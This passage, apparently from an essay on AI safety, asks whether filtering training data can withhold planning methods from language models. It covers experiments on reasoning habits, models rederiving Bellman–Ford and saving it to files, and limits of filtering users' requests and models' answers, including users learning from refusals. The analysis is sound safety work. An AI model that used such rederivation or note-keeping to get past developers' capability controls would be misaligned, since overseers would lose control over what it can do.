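To find out whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first gave Llama a small set of examples that displayed them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked equally well if the reasoning showed the habits, but examples padded with meaningless text didn't help.

The experiment most relevant to filtering changed Llama's training text. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they displayed the habits and had a larger model rewrite both groups in the same format. They then trained one copy of Llama further on 8.3 million tokens rich in the habits, and another on the same amount of text with hardly any. After practice on Countdown, the first copy matched Qwen, while the second improved only a little.

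This is the best evidence that a developer can influence what rewards teach a model by choosing the text it trains on beforehand. It is weaker evidence for filtering, because the second copy of Llama had already gone through ordinary pretraining, which must have included plenty of text with these habits. The experiment changed how readily Llama used the habits, but it did not withhold a method. Supplying what Llama had been missing also took only 8.3 million tokens. A larger Llama with 70 billion parameters showed the habits more often without help, although it still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

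Training did not always preserve the habit of working backwards. When the examples showed all four habits, training strengthened checking and abandoning bad approaches, while the other two, including working backwards, faded. When the examples showed only working backwards and abandoning bad approaches, both persisted. Countdown evidently rewards some habits more than others, and tasks with long chains of consequences might favour different ones.

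The researchers also found that checking and changing course were rare even in collections of mathematical web pages, presumably because people seldom publish their false starts. A developer would therefore have less written-out reasoning of this kind to filter out than stories and recipes in which someone thinks ahead. But removing it would probably produce a model that learned less from practice in every subject.

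### The value of a delay

A method that a model can rederive may still be worth withholding, because rederivation takes time and often fails. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Bellman–Ford in 22.7% of attempts. Someone who needs a correct answer on the first try can't rely on that. Someone who can test the answers and is willing to try ten times has a better chance:

$$1 - (1 - 0.227)^{10} \approx 92\%.$$

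A model that rederives a method in an ordinary conversation doesn't retain it afterwards, because its weights don't change, so the next user has to start again. This protection is weaker for a model that keeps notes during long tasks, because it only has to rederive the method once and save it to a file to be able to reuse it. A developer who trains a later model on transcripts of those tasks would pass the method on without noticing.

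A model can also rederive only part of a method. Pascal could average over outcomes but had no rule for choices, and a model that works out how to find shortest routes may not see that the same recursion handles chance events such as rain or spoiled peaches. A partial method is less useful to someone who wants a model to pursue a distant goal through many uncertain steps. It is hard to predict how much less useful, because ordinary planning rarely needs the full equation, and a model could often get by with part of the method and a few rules of thumb.

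Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the developer does with the time. A filtered model that doesn't yet plan well might be easier to study, or safer to use for some jobs. But it would also perform worse on legitimate tasks from the first day, whereas withholding a detail about a virus doesn't affect most users.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter users' requests and the model's answers. Such filtering is difficult because the same request may be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. Users can also learn from refusals which requests are close to the dangerous information. Planning would be especially hard to filter, because the filter would have to allow the many ordinary requests to plan journeys, budgets and building work.
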